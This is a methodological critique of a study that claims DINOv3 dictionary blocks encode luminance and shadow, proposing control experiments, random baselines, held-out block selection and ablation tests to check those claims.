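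The luminance block, however, represents the light that arrives, not the lamp. A three-dimensional block could store Georghiades and colleagues' three-number description of a lamp, with the lamp's strength as the block's norm and the lamp's direction in its coordinates. The norm would then be the same for every position of a sun of constant strength, but the luminance block's norm rose and fell as the sun moved.

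Fel and colleagues reported changes in azimuth and elevation but none in the sun's strength. Luminance and shadow therefore both depended on the sun's position, much as one lamp angle produced two apparent factors on the curved strip. The effect of elevation is easy to calculate for an upright object on level ground:

| Sun elevation | Light on the ground (overhead sun = 1) | Length of shadow (height of object = 1) |
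|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.26 | 3.73 |
| 30° | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |

Rendering the same scenes with a sun twice as strong would separate luminance from the amount of shadow, because the light on the ground would double while the shadows stayed the same length. The norm of a true luminance block should rise, and the norm of a block for the amount of shadow should hardly change. If both norms rose, the two blocks might instead be parts of a single description of the sun, like the split factors in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test.

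The curve for an elevation of 90 degrees adds little to the evidence. Changing the azimuth does not move a sun that is directly overhead, so the norm and the luminance must both stay constant.

Changing the materials would test two other readings. If the luminance block responds less to an object when it is painted darker, the block measures the brightness of the picture, a possibility that darker skin also raised for the Yale faces. One could also paint a dark patch on the ground in the shape of a shadow. If the shadow block responds as strongly to the paint as to the real shadow, it may only detect dark ground.

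Fel and colleagues also write that an SAE would break lighting into many directions, one for each region and intensity, but they report no SAE results on these renderings. The claim is plausible for a factor that traces a curve, but their main evidence for luminance is a norm, which is a single number. The activation of a single SAE direction could rise and fall with luminance just as well. Ranking an SAE's directions on the same images would show how many are needed to match the block.

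### Two blocks chosen from thousands

Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 4,096 to 32,768 blocks on DINOv3. With so many blocks, the best match to luminance can look impressive by chance. Neighbouring sun positions give similar images, so a sweep of the sun contains fewer independent measurements than images. If a sweep amounted to six independent measurements and every block's norm were random noise, each block would have a 0.7 percent chance of correlating with luminance above 0.9, so about 240 of 32,768 blocks would. With ten independent measurements, about six blocks would.

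The two lighting blocks are unlikely to be pure noise, since a noisy block would have to match by chance on one object after another. However, the ranking used all twelve objects and favoured blocks that behaved consistently across them, so the blocks' response on all twelve is partly a result of how Fel and colleagues chose them. A fairer check would choose the blocks by ranking them on six objects, then measure how well the chosen blocks match on the other six.

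Choosing blocks and testing them on the same data does not always inflate their score. In Chang and Krutsylo's version of the artificial test, the Grassmannian blocks scored 86.78 percent when chosen on separate data and 86.79 percent when chosen on the test data. But that test had 100,000 examples, and a block is much more likely to score well by chance on a dozen objects under one moving sun.

A baseline would show how good a match the search finds by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. In a standard analysis, parts of its brain seemed to respond, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of places they searched. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a test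 at the 5 percent level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

A luminance block could well appear even in a random network, because bright and dark patches produce different activations there too. If it did, the block would reflect the brightness of the pixels and not something DINOv3 learned. Shadows should be harder to distinguish from dark paint in a random network's activations, so comparing DINOv3 with a random network would be more informative for the shadow block, particularly with the painted patches included.

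Another baseline keeps DINOv3 unchanged and replaces the learned blocks with random ones. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs for language models, fixing parts of the SAEs at random values or keeping those parts close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. If the best of 32,768 random blocks followed luminance as closely as the learned block, the learned block's match with luminance would not be evidence that the featurizer had isolated lighting.

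Fel and colleagues tested whether noise could produce the finer repeating patterns in the response of a different feature, a block that follows the orientation of curves in an older vision network. Two of these patterns accounted for 18.3 and 12.0 percent of the variance, compared with 0.04 percent each under noise. They reported no equivalent test for lighting.

### Changing a block instead of watching it

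The lighting experiment compares a block with the scene but never alters the block. Fel and colleagues describe their analysis up to that point as "purely statistical". They then set the values of blocks in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, while it made pictures. Changing one block's values produced differently twisted pretzels, and changing other blocks varied hats and cups of coffee. This is good evidence that blocks can control a generator, but it is not evidence about the luminance or shadow block in DINOv3. Testing a lighting block in a generator would also require checking for side effects, such as the pose changes that accompanied lighting edits in faces and animals.

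The test is harder to design in DINOv3 because the blocks describe the network's final layer, so removing one can only affect tasks that use the network's output, such as estimating the distance to each part of a scene. One could remove the luminance block's contribution, run an existing depth estimator on the remaining output, and compare the change in its estimates with the change caused by removing random blocks of similar size and activity.

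Chang and Krutsylo made this kind of comparison for object categories, using simple predictors trained on DINOv3's output. Removing the ordinary block chosen for a category lowered the predictor's average precision, a score for how well it ranks patches, by 6.3 points. Removing similar random blocks lowered it by 0.02. The chosen block mattered, but the size of the drop suggests that the rest of the activation still held most of the information the predictor used. When Chang and Krutsylo used object labels to guide the training of the blocks, the drop was 47 points.

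Jerpelea and Ananthram likewise found, in DINOv3 and another vision model, that they had to remove quite a few blocks together to see the effect on a feature. So if removing the luminance block alone left the depth estimates unchanged, the estimates might still depend on lighting through other blocks. A fuller test would remove the highest-ranked lighting blocks one after another and record when the estimates begin to change.
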